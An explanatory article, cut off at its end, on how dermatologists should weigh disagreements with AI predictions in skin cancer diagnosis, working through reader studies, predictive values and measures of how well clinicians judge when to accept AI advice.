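# When a clinician and an AI prediction disagree in skin cancer diagnosis

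## How skin cancer is diagnosed and where an AI prediction comes in

Skin cancer is a malignant growth of cells in the skin, and diagnosing it means finding the few dangerous spots among many harmless ones. Doctors call any spot, mole or growth they are assessing a lesion. They look at it with the naked eye and then through a magnifying lens. If they are still worried, they cut it out, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Over the past decade, researchers have trained computer models to classify photographs of lesions, and some clinicians now see a model's prediction beside their own judgement. The two often differ, and what the clinician should do about it depends partly on how accurate each tends to be and partly on what they disagree about.

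### The lesions

Melanoma is a cancer of the cells that make the skin's pigment. It is rarer than other skin cancers but more likely to spread quickly, and has a higher death rate. In the UK, almost everyone with stage 1 melanoma survives at least five years, compared with around 7 in 10 people at stage 3, according to Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer in primary care*, a guide for general practitioners (GPs).

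Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are the two main types of non-melanoma skin cancer, of which England has around 204,000 new cases a year. Basal cell carcinoma grows from the deepest layer of the epidermis, the skin's outer covering. It rarely spreads to other organs, and doctors can almost always treat it. Squamous cell carcinoma grows from the flatter cells above that layer. It can spread, but patients do well if doctors catch it early. Actinic keratoses are rough, scaly patches of sun-damaged skin. They are not cancer, but a few turn into squamous cell carcinoma, so clinicians treat or watch them.

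People most often confuse melanoma with the nevus, an ordinary benign mole. They can also mistake a seborrhoeic keratosis for melanoma, because this harmless, warty growth can be dark and ragged.

### One lesion, from first look to microscope

Suppose a 60-year-old man shows his GP a brown patch on his back that he says has grown since the spring, and the GP sees two shades of brown in it. British GPs can score a pigmented lesion on the weighted 7-point checklist: two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, and one each for a diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. Three points justify an urgent referral, and this patch scores four. In areas with a teledermatology service, the GP photographs the lesion and sends the pictures to a specialist to assess. An AI prediction can come in at this stage, because some services run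 the pictures through a model before a specialist sees them.

At the hospital, a dermatologist examines the patch by dermoscopy, using an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface. NICE's *Melanoma*, a guideline from the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatment, recommends that a trained professional use dermoscopy on every pigmented lesion that GPs refer. A camera on the lens can send the same view to a model, and the prediction then appears while the dermatologist is still deciding.

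The dermatologist can discharge the man and tell him to come back if the patch changes. If the patch looks atypical but does not need removing yet, NICE recommends taking baseline photographs and comparing the lesion with them three months later. The dermatologist can also remove it. Patient.info's *Malignant melanoma of skin* says that melanoma should be diagnosed with an excisional biopsy, which removes the whole lesion, rather than a sample, through the full thickness of the skin.

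Studies use histopathology, a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue, to decide whether the clinician or the model was right, although pathologists also make mistakes. Pathologists only examine lesions that are removed, so if a dermatologist discharges a patient despite a model's warning, nobody learns who was right unless a cancer shows up later.

The NICE melanoma guideline still advises against routinely using computer-assisted diagnostic tools on pigmented lesions, but that recommendation dates from 2015 and predates nearly all the models now in use. In May 2025, NICE recommended one AI system, DERM, for NHS teledermatology under specific conditions while researchers gather more evidence.

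### Sensitivity, specificity and what a warning is worth

Most image models give each lesion a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer or the clinic sets a threshold above which the lesion counts as suspicious. The invented counts below are for a model that scores 1,000 lesions, 50 of which are cancers.

| | Cancer | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold (flagged) | 45 | 190 | 235 |
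| Score below threshold (cleared) | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%. A dermatologist looking at a flagged lesion needs to know how likely it is to be cancer, which neither figure gives. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that are cancers, here 45 of 235, or 19%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are benign, here 760 of 765, or just over 99%. A dermatologist who rejected every flag in this clinic would be right about four times out of five but would miss 45 cancers.

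Predictive values depend on the mix of patients. If the same model assessed 1,000 lesions, half of them cancers, it would flag 450 cancers and 100 benign lesions, so 82% of its flags would be correct. This matters when reading research because half the lesions in many study sets are malignant, a far higher proportion than most clinics see. Changing the threshold also changes the figures. A lower threshold might catch 48 of the 50 cancers in the table but flag 380 benign lesions instead of 190. Some apparent disagreements between a clinician and a model are therefore disagreements about where to set the threshold.

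### The tools

The longest-established tools are image classifiers that advise a clinician. Most are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), programs that learn from thousands of labelled photographs which visual patterns go with which diagnosis. *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device* is a typical test of one. Thirty-six US dermatologists judged 50 lesions, half of them malignant, first alone and then with the device's output. With the output, sensitivity and specificity rose for both diagnosis and management, meaning what the dermatologist would do about the lesion.

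Triage systems sort referrals before a specialist sees them. One such system, DERM, was live across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England by October 2026 and can discharge patients with harmless lesions there without a dermatologist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*).

Foundation models are newer. Developers first train a large network on a huge collection of images without the diagnoses, so that it learns their general structure, and then adapt it to particular tasks with a much smaller labelled set. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PanDerm, built from more than 2 million images from 11 institutions. The images included close-up photographs, dermoscopic images, whole-body photographs and microscope slides. PanDerm often beat earlier models while using a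 tenth of the labelled data. In one of the team's reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose stored images, PanDerm's support improved clinicians' accuracy on dermoscopic images by 11%.

General chatbots, which run on large language models, accept photographs as well as questions. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of the most capable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch gave them pictures of lesions and asked for a diagnosis, a confidence level, a second-choice diagnosis, and whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, biopsy or follow-up.

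### What the clinician knows and the model usually does not

The man with the brown patch said that it had grown. A single photograph cannot show a change in size or a change in sensation, which are two of the seven items on the GP's checklist. A change in size alone scores two of the three points needed for a referral.

The dermatologist can also look at the rest of his back. Clinicians use the "ugly duckling" sign, which means that a mole that looks unlike the patient's other moles is suspicious even if it would look ordinary on someone else. *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* (2026) notes that clinicians also consider age, sex and body site, and argues that most existing models do not make full use of this wider diagnostic process. An earlier system did compare a lesion with its neighbours, but it assumed a fixed number of them, although the number varies between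 patients.

The clinician's other advantage is touch, which can reveal the grittiness of an actinic keratosis or a firm lump under the surface. Cancer Research UK warns GPs that specialists who assess pictures remotely can't feel the lesion. A teledermatologist who disagrees with a model may therefore have little more information than the model had.

Developers are narrowing some of these gaps. PanDerm can compare dermoscopic images of one lesion taken months apart, and in another reader study by Yan and colleagues it outperformed clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from such sequences. A clinician who wants to overrule a model because of the patient's history should therefore first check whether the model had that history.

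### What there is to disagree about

A clinician and a model can disagree about the diagnosis, the plan, or how certain to be, and they can disagree about one of these without disagreeing about the others. In Lynch's test, both chatbots diagnosed a seborrhoeic keratosis on a leg as actinic keratosis, while a CNN that Lynch ran alongside them classified it as squamous cell carcinoma. Both diagnoses were wrong, but the patient would have stayed under care on any of the three outputs. In a clinic, a disagreement about the name of such a lesion might not change what happens next.

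Menzies, Sinz and colleagues ran a prospective trial of a phone-based AI in specialist clinics, reported in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis*. The AI diagnosed 172 suspicious lesions about as accurately as the specialists, with a gap of 1.2%, according to HealthDay's *AI Accurate in Diagnosing Suspicious Skin Lesions* (2023). But the experts made better treatment decisions in the management part of the trial, which covered 5,696 lesions on 66 high-risk patients. Harald Kittler, one of the investigators, explained in MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI are as reliable as those made by medical experts* that the AI tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than an expert would.

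A difference in certainty is easier to overlook. Suppose the dermatologist removes the brown patch believing that the chance of melanoma is one in ten, while the model's score is 0.9. Both estimates support removal. But if the pathologist then reports a benign nevus, the dermatologist will accept the result, while a colleague who had taken the 0.9 at face value might ask for a second look at the slide. A high score can also be wrong. In Lynch's set, GPT-6 Astra classified a thin melanoma with very little pigment as basal cell carcinoma, at 95% confidence.

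### Why neither can be presumed right

In June 2026, Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues published *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* in *JAMA Dermatology*. Thomas teaches dermoscopy in Lyon, where students had begun to ask why they should learn its complicated criteria if software could apply them. He said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that most earlier comparisons of doctors with AI had been rather unfair to the doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation. The team therefore used an existing teaching test that went well beyond melanomas and nevi and included rare lesions such as Merkel cell tumours.

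Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test, which asked them to place each lesion in one of nine categories. Each of the 1,117 cases included a close-up photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's details. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that physicians were right 65.9% of the time on average, with 59.1% for those with less than a year of dermoscopy experience and 74.2% for experts with more than ten years. PanDerm was right 72.2% of the time using only the dermoscopic image, and an older CNN was right 56.7% of the time.

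So, on average, a beginner who disagrees with PanDerm is more likely to be wrong than the model is, while an expert who disagrees with it is very slightly more likely to be right. If exactly one of the expert and PanDerm were right in 20 of every 100 cases, a gap in accuracy of two percentage points would mean that the expert was right in 11 of those 20 and PanDerm in 9. With odds that close, it would be unsafe for an expert to ignore the model or for a service to let the model overrule the expert.

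The ranking also changes with the question. When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, PanDerm had higher balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) than the physicians, at 0.82 against 0.65, and higher specificity, at 94% against 65%. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians in general had higher sensitivity than the AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages. If all the figures were calculated on the same basis, they would imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm and 65% for the physicians, so the claim about the most experienced dermatologists is safer.

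A version of PanDerm that also received the close-up photographs and patient details scored lower, at 66.3%. The investigators attributed part of the drop to the close-ups, which were more complex than the model's training images. Both versions missed melanomas on the palms and soles, which seem to have been scarce in the training data. The study was also limited by its participants. Most of the physicians were French, with a median age of 33 according to the Institut national du cancer, France's national cancer institute, and few of the patients had darker skin.

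Lynch's test suggests that older networks are still useful, although the results from Anriot and colleagues could make them seem obsolete. Lynch took Inception v3, a CNN that Google published in 2015, and trained it further for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images from a public archive. The test used 200 lesions with histopathology results from *MILK10k* (2025), a public dataset that pairs a close-up of each lesion with a dermoscopic image. The table gives the number of lesions for which each system's first choice was correct.

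| Histopathology result | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

GPT-6 Astra identified every basal cell carcinoma, but it overused that diagnosis, giving it for 75 lesions, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly overused actinic keratosis, giving that diagnosis 53 times when there were only 20 cases. The CNN's mistakes on melanoma were more worrying, because for 14 of the 17 it missed, its first choice was a harmless nevus or seborrhoeic keratosis. A clinician who knows which errors a tool tends to make can better judge how much weight to give an answer of "basal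 cell carcinoma" or "nevus".

The test has limits. All the lesions, including the benign ones, had looked worrying enough to biopsy, so they were harder to classify than typical moles seen in a clinic. The CNN had trained on images from the same international archive that released the test set, though Lynch excluded every image of the test lesions and of the patients they came from. The chatbots had no such preparation, and they received a single prompt that didn't include age, body site or history. With 30 melanomas, the difference between 13 and 11 could easily be due to chance. No dermatologist read the same 200 lesions, so the result compares the tools with each other but not with a clinician.

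Agreement between a clinician and a model doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 networks of five designs on a large public collection of dermoscopic images and found far more images that every network got wrong than chance would produce. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. Agreement between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the recorded one, measured by kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong.

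The comparison images were only ones that every network had got right, which exaggerates the contrast, and some of the recorded diagnoses may be wrong. But the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (a kappa of 0.275, down from 0.456), which mislabelling would not explain. They had difficulty with 18 of the 270 images because the photographs were blurred or otherwise poor, and a clinician can retake a photograph while the patient is still in the room.

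## Counting what disagreements do to accuracy

A model's prediction affects a clinician's accuracy only if the clinician changes a diagnosis after seeing it, and clinicians rarely change a diagnosis that the model agrees with. The effect therefore depends on who is right about each lesion they disagree on and whether the clinician switches to the model's diagnosis. Counting these cases shows how many diagnoses improved and how many got worse.

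### The four cells

When a dermatologist and a model each classify a lesion as a melanoma or a nevus, both can be right, only the model can be right, only the dermatologist can be right, or both can be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) counted how many images fell into each case. The study is old for this field but still good to learn from because they published the full table, including how often the dermatologists switched their answers in each case.

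In 2019, twelve dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each worked alone to diagnose a different set of 100 dermoscopic images, 50 of biopsy-verified melanomas and 50 of biopsy-verified nevi. They then reviewed the same images, this time seeing their earlier answer, a CNN's diagnosis and the CNN's confidence in it. The investigators had told them that half the lesions were melanomas and that the CNN was about 80% accurate.

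| | Share of images | How often the dermatologist switched |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 46% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 10% | 39% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% |

Unaided, the dermatologists were right on 65% of the images, made up of the 55% that both they and the CNN got right and the 10% that only they got right. The CNN was right on 82%, made up of the same 55% and the 27% that only it got right. They disagreed on 37% of the images, and the CNN was right on nearly three-quarters of those.

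The dermatologists' accuracy with the CNN's help follows from the same table:

Assisted accuracy = both right + (only AI right × rate of switching) + (only clinician right × rate of holding firm)

= 55% + (27% × 0.46) + (10% × 0.61) = 73.5%

The investigators measured 73.6%, and the small difference comes from rounding. In every 100 images, the dermatologists corrected about 12 wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 4 right ones.

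That is a clear improvement on 65%, but the dermatologists and the CNN together were still more than 8 points below the CNN's 82% alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the baseline should be whichever of the human and the AI is more accurate alone, which here is the CNN. A dermatologist who always knew whether to believe their own diagnosis or the CNN's would have reached 92%, getting wrong only the images that both got wrong.

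Guo and colleagues also measure two losses separately, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it on the wrong cases. They compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. That benchmark can't be calculated from a published table, but the 92% ceiling allows a rough version. The dermatologists switched on about 16 of every 100 images. If they had made all 16 switches where only the CNN was right, their accuracy would have been about 81%. So of the 18.5 points between their accuracy and the ceiling, they lost about 8 by switching on the wrong images and about 11 by switching too rarely.

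The formula needs an extra term when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because the clinician and the model can then disagree and both be wrong. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a reader study of throat disease, recorded 429 disagreements. In 87 of them, both the reader and the model were wrong, so switching to the model's answer would not have corrected the diagnosis.

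When a study reports only the two separate accuracies, multiplying them gives an estimate of the cells, as in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). This assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated. With accuracies of 65% and 82%, this method estimates that both are wrong on 6% of images, close to the 8% that Maron and colleagues counted. The estimate can be much less accurate if the same lesions are hard for both, as they were in the study by Cino and colleagues.

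### Which mistakes the dermatologists corrected

Missed melanomas and false alarms count equally towards accuracy, so it matters which way the dermatologists switched. In the study by Maron and colleagues, 72% of the switches were from benign to malignant. Sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, while specificity barely changed (70.6% to 72.4%). Of the 8 or 9 extra correct diagnoses per 100 images, all but about one were melanomas that the dermatologists had first called nevi. The investigators suggest that the CNN was more confident about these melanomas, and that dermatologists switch more readily to a malignant diagnosis than to a benign one.

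The gain was nearly all in melanomas, so accuracy would rise less in a clinic that sees few of them. If 5% of the lesions had been melanomas, with the same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would have risen only from 70.0% to 72.5%, although the dermatologists would still have recognised 15 more of every 100 melanomas.

Fewer than 15 of those 100 patients would necessarily have benefited. The dermatologists had only to name each lesion, and in practice they would have removed some of those they hesitantly called nevi. When the investigators recounted low-confidence "nevus" answers as melanomas, sensitivity went up. The dermatologists also had no patient history. Little is known about how they would switch their answers with a patient in front of them. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a review of 11 prospective studies, found only one that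 reported how dermatologists performed with AI assistance.

### Telling right advice from wrong

The dermatologists switched 46% of the time when the CNN was right and they were wrong, and 39% of the time when it was the other way round. To interpret a pair of rates like this, Berger and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people pick out a signal from noise. They calculate two quantities. The ability to tell right advice from wrong is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality, is called c. If H is the rate of switching when the AI is right and F is the rate when it is wrong, then:

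d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For Maron's dermatologists, z(0.46) is −0.10 and z(0.39) is −0.28, so d′ is about 0.18 and c is about 0.19. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, so these dermatologists leaned slightly towards keeping their own diagnosis.

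A d′ of 0.18 is very low. If a dermatologist with that d′ saw two disagreements, one in which the AI was right and one in which it was wrong, they would correctly tell which was which 55% of the time. Guessing, which corresponds to a d′ of 0, would give 50%, while a d′ of 1 would give 76% and a d′ of 2 would give 92%. The true value for these dermatologists may be zero, since there were only 12 of them and the confidence intervals for the two switching rates overlap almost completely.

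The dermatologists' accuracy improved so much mostly because the CNN was right in most of the disagreements. If they had switched answers just as often but on randomly chosen images, their accuracy would still have reached about 72.5%. Maron and colleagues credit the improvement partly to the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the CNN, but on these figures that ability added only about one percentage point.

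When Maron's dermatologists disagreed with the CNN, its confidence averaged 65.4% if it was right and 32.9% if it was wrong. They made limited use of this clue. The CNN's confidence averaged 63.3% when they switched and 53.7% when they did not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. That benefit depends on people acting on the confidence score. The dermatologists may have started to do so after seeing their results halfway through the assisted round. They then switched in 52% of the disagreements in which they were wrong, up from 39%, although the improvement in their overall performance could have been due to chance.

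*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 223 dermatologists, with almost the same split across the four cells: both right 53%, only the AI right 26%, only the dermatologist right 11%, both wrong 10%. But accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, because these dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer. They switched 10% of the time when the AI was right and 14% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about −0.22 and a c of about 1.17. Following the AI every time would have raised their accuracy from 64% to 79%.

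The slightly negative d′ may be due more to the experiment than to the dermatologists. The AI was simulated, and the investigators randomly chose which 5 of its 24 predictions would be wrong and how confident each would look, so its confidence did not indicate whether a prediction was wrong. This doesn't explain why the dermatologists were so reluctant to switch, especially as they too had heard that the AI was about 80% accurate.

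Low values of d′ also occur outside dermatology. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, readers switched in 39.2% of the disagreements in which the model was right and in 23.5% of those in which they had been right. Their d′ was about 0.45, higher than in either skin study.

### When the clinician is more accurate

With a d′ as low as 0.18, Maron's dermatologists would have done best to accept the CNN's diagnosis every time. That would be a bad policy for a clinician who is more accurate than the AI, and the same tool can be more accurate than one doctor but less accurate than another, as with PanDerm. In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, an algorithm's first choice was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for trainees and 61.8% for attending dermatologists. After seeing the algorithm's top three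 diagnoses, the trainees changed 41 of their 144 answers, 29 of them to the correct one, which raised their accuracy to 58.3%.

The table below shows Maron's figures with the clinician and the AI swapped, so that only the clinician is right on 27% of lesions and only the AI on 10%.

| What the clinician does in a disagreement | Accuracy if the AI is the more accurate | Accuracy if the clinician is the more accurate |
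|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 65% | 82% |
| Switches as Maron's dermatologists did | 73.5% | 76% |
| Always switches | 82% | 65% |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 92% | 92% |

The switching rates that raised the accuracy of Maron's dermatologists by more than 8 points would lower the more accurate clinician's by about 6. When this clinician and the AI disagree, the AI is wrong 2.7 times as often as it is right. Switching would therefore improve the clinician's accuracy only if they were more than 2.7 times as likely to switch when the AI is right as when it is wrong. Maron's dermatologists were only 1.2 times as likely.

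In the model that Berger and colleagues use, a neutral c is best when the clinician and the AI are about equally accurate. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI should be more willing to accept its advice, and one who is more accurate should be more sceptical. How sceptical depends on d′. With a d′ of 0.18, the expert in the table should almost never switch. With a d′ of 1, the expert should switch in about 31% of the disagreements in which the AI is right and 7% of those in which it is wrong, but that would raise accuracy only from 82% to 83%. With a d′ of 2, the expert's accuracy could reach 87%.

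Experts may well have a higher d′ than other people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. The combination tended to beat both the humans and the AI when the humans were more accurate, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time.

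Other evidence gives experts less reason to assume that a weaker model's advice will help. Berger and colleagues, whose ten-dataset comparison included two on skin cancer, found no systematic difference in d′ or c between stronger and weaker performers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier study with 420 papers on generative AI. This time, people gained a lot from the AI when it performed better than they did, but not when it performed worse.

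### What agreement does to confidence

The dermatologists in Maron's study also rated how sure they were of each diagnosis. The table gives their average confidence in each cell, before and after they saw the CNN's answer, along with the CNN's confidence.

| | Dermatologist alone | Dermatologist with AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.9% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Only the AI right | 60.8% | 46.0% | 65.4% |
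| Only the dermatologist right | 63.2% | 47.9% | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 62.3% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

Disagreement with the CNN lowered the dermatologists' confidence by about 15 points, whether or not they had been right to begin with. Agreement raised their confidence, including when both were wrong, which was the case for about one in eight of the diagnoses on which they agreed.

None of this affects assisted accuracy, because the diagnosis stays the same, but it could affect the patient. As Maron and colleagues note, a dermatologist who is more confident in a diagnosis is also more confident about whether to remove the lesion. One who is unsure about a supposed nevus might remove it to be safe, but might leave it in place if the CNN also classifies it as benign, even when it is a melanoma. The CNN's confidence was a clue here too, averaging 35.8% when both were wrong and 74.5% when both were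 right.

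## Deciding whether to keep or change a diagnosis

In experiments, whether clinicians change a diagnosis after seeing a different one from an AI depends largely on how confident they were initially and how confident the model appears. Both are reasonable guides if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, and several newer studies have measured how often it does.

### What made 302 raters switch

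In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 raters from 41 countries to an online diagnosis game. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or GPs. Each batch contained 28 dermoscopic images, four from each of seven categories: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (grouped with the earliest squamous cell carcinomas), nevus, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless nodule) and vascular lesions. The raters diagnosed each image alone and then again with support from a CNN.

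The investigators displayed the CNN's output in three ways, but only a list of probabilities for all seven diagnoses improved the raters' accuracy, from 63.6% to 77.0%. Each batch contained equal numbers of each diagnosis, so the fair comparison is with the CNN's average accuracy across the seven, which was 77.7% on the full test set. On average, then, the raters became about as accurate as the CNN but not more accurate.

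The raters disagreed with the CNN's first choice 1,313 times and switched to it in 685 of those cases (52%). To study the role of confidence, the investigators timed the answers instead of asking raters how sure they were, and counted an answer as confident if it was quicker than the rater's own average.

| How often raters changed their first diagnosis | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
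| All raters, on all images | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Experts, on images where they disagreed with the CNN | 29.8% | 53.9% |

The top row overstates the importance of confidence because it includes images on which the rater and the CNN agreed. A rater who is sure of an easy diagnosis usually has the same answer as the CNN, so there is nothing to change. Confidence still seems to matter in the bottom row, which covers only disagreements, but there were only about 15 experts and the confidence intervals overlap.

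Raters with less than a year of dermoscopy experience tended to accept the CNN's diagnosis even when they were confident in their own. This helped them, since the least experienced raters gained the most from the CNN, but it would not help with a bad model. When the investigators falsified some of the predictions, both novices and experts became less accurate.

### How much the model's output should count

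When raters changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the CNN's top diagnosis. They switched more often when the CNN gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept their original diagnosis, the CNN had usually ranked it second or third.

A large gap is a good reason to switch if the probabilities can be trusted. Suppose that melanoma and nevus are the only serious candidates, that they are equally common among the lesions in question, and that a dermatologist thinks nevus three times as likely. The CNN gives melanoma 60% and nevus 30%, which makes melanoma twice as likely. If the two judgements are independent, the dermatologist can multiply the odds:

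Odds of melanoma = 1/3 × 60/30 = 2/3

Nevus is still the better diagnosis, with a probability of 60%. But if the CNN had given melanoma 85% and nevus 5%, the odds of melanoma would be 1/3 × 85/5, or nearly 6 to 1, and the dermatologist should switch.

In practice the CNN should count for somewhat less than this. Its prediction and the dermatologist's judgement are based on the same lesion, and Cino and colleagues found that the two tend to be wrong on the same images. Also, if nevi are much more common than melanomas, both judgements already reflect that, so multiplying them counts the difference twice.

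*Beyond Accuracy* distinguishes two ways a model's probabilities can go wrong. The first is poor calibration, where predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are not right 80% of the time. Developers can often correct this afterwards by rescaling the scores. The second is that the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Rescaling does not help here, because it leaves the predictions ranked in the same order of confidence.

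One model did well on this second point in Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals recorded a diagnosis for each suspected melanoma and removed it. The study compared the dermatologists' diagnoses of 1,571 lesions with those of ADAE, an open-source group of CNNs that classifies lesions as melanoma or not. On the 232 lesions where ADAE was most confident, it recognised every melanoma and had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.928 for the dermatologists. On the 240 where it was least confident, its balanced accuracy was 0.526, barely better than guessing, against 0.624 for the dermatologists. A dermatologist could safely give little weight to a disagreement with ADAE when its confidence is that low.

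It also matters which of the two suspects melanoma. The totals that Heinlein and colleagues report imply 453 disagreements. The dermatologists were right in 236 of them and ADAE in 217. In 359 of the disagreements, only ADAE had called the lesion a melanoma, and 40% of those lesions were melanomas, about the same as the 42% among all the lesions in the test. In the other 94, only the dermatologist had called it a melanoma, and 22% were. A dermatologist who had diagnosed something else and then saw ADAE's warning would therefore have been wrong four times in ten, and would be wrong less often in a clinic where melanoma is less common.

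Clinicians also give weight to what looks like supporting evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians written questions, then showed them answers from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians accepted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.74, well above the values for skin images in Maron's and Küper's studies.

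The citations did not improve this ability. When the physicians thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 76.9% of the correct answers but rejected only 34.8% of the wrong ones. When they thought none did, they adopted 34.0% of the correct answers and rejected 92.0% of the wrong ones. In the previous section's measures, c falls from 0.91 to −0.56 and d′ from 0.99 to 0.34 when a source seems supportive. The physicians became much more willing to accept an answer and, if anything, worse at judging it. However, they rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Also, only 48 cases involved wrong advice that contradicted a correct physician.

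### Whether a confident expert should ignore the AI

The experts in the 2020 experiment gained 13.4 percentage points from the CNN when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and lost 0.7 points when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that highly confident experts should ignore AI support or not use it.

The advice is stronger than the result supports. The confidence interval for the change among confident experts runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. These experts still switched in three out of ten disagreements, and the switches that helped roughly offset those that hurt. Ignoring the CNN would have saved them time with little loss of accuracy, but they might have done better by switching only when the CNN was right.

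The rule also depends on how accurate confident experts are compared with the model. Suppose an expert correctly diagnoses 90% of the lesions they feel sure of, and a model correctly diagnoses 80% of the same lesions. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the expert's errors are unrelated to the model's, only the expert is right on 18% of lesions (0.9 × 0.2) and only the model is right on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The expert is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%, and should keep the diagnosis but be much less sure of it. If the model were 90% accurate, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagree, and if it were more accurate than that, the expert should switch.

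Heinlein's study allows a direct test, because the dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

| Dermatologist's confidence | Lesions | Balanced accuracy, dermatologists | Balanced accuracy, ADAE | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Sensitivity, ADAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36 | 0.508 | 0.754 | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 0.588 | 0.761 | 50.0% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 424 | 0.662 | 0.767 | 54.6% | 87.2% |
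| 4 | 575 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 73.3% | 94.2% |
| 5 (highest) | 425 | 0.899 | 0.820 | 87.6% | 94.2% |

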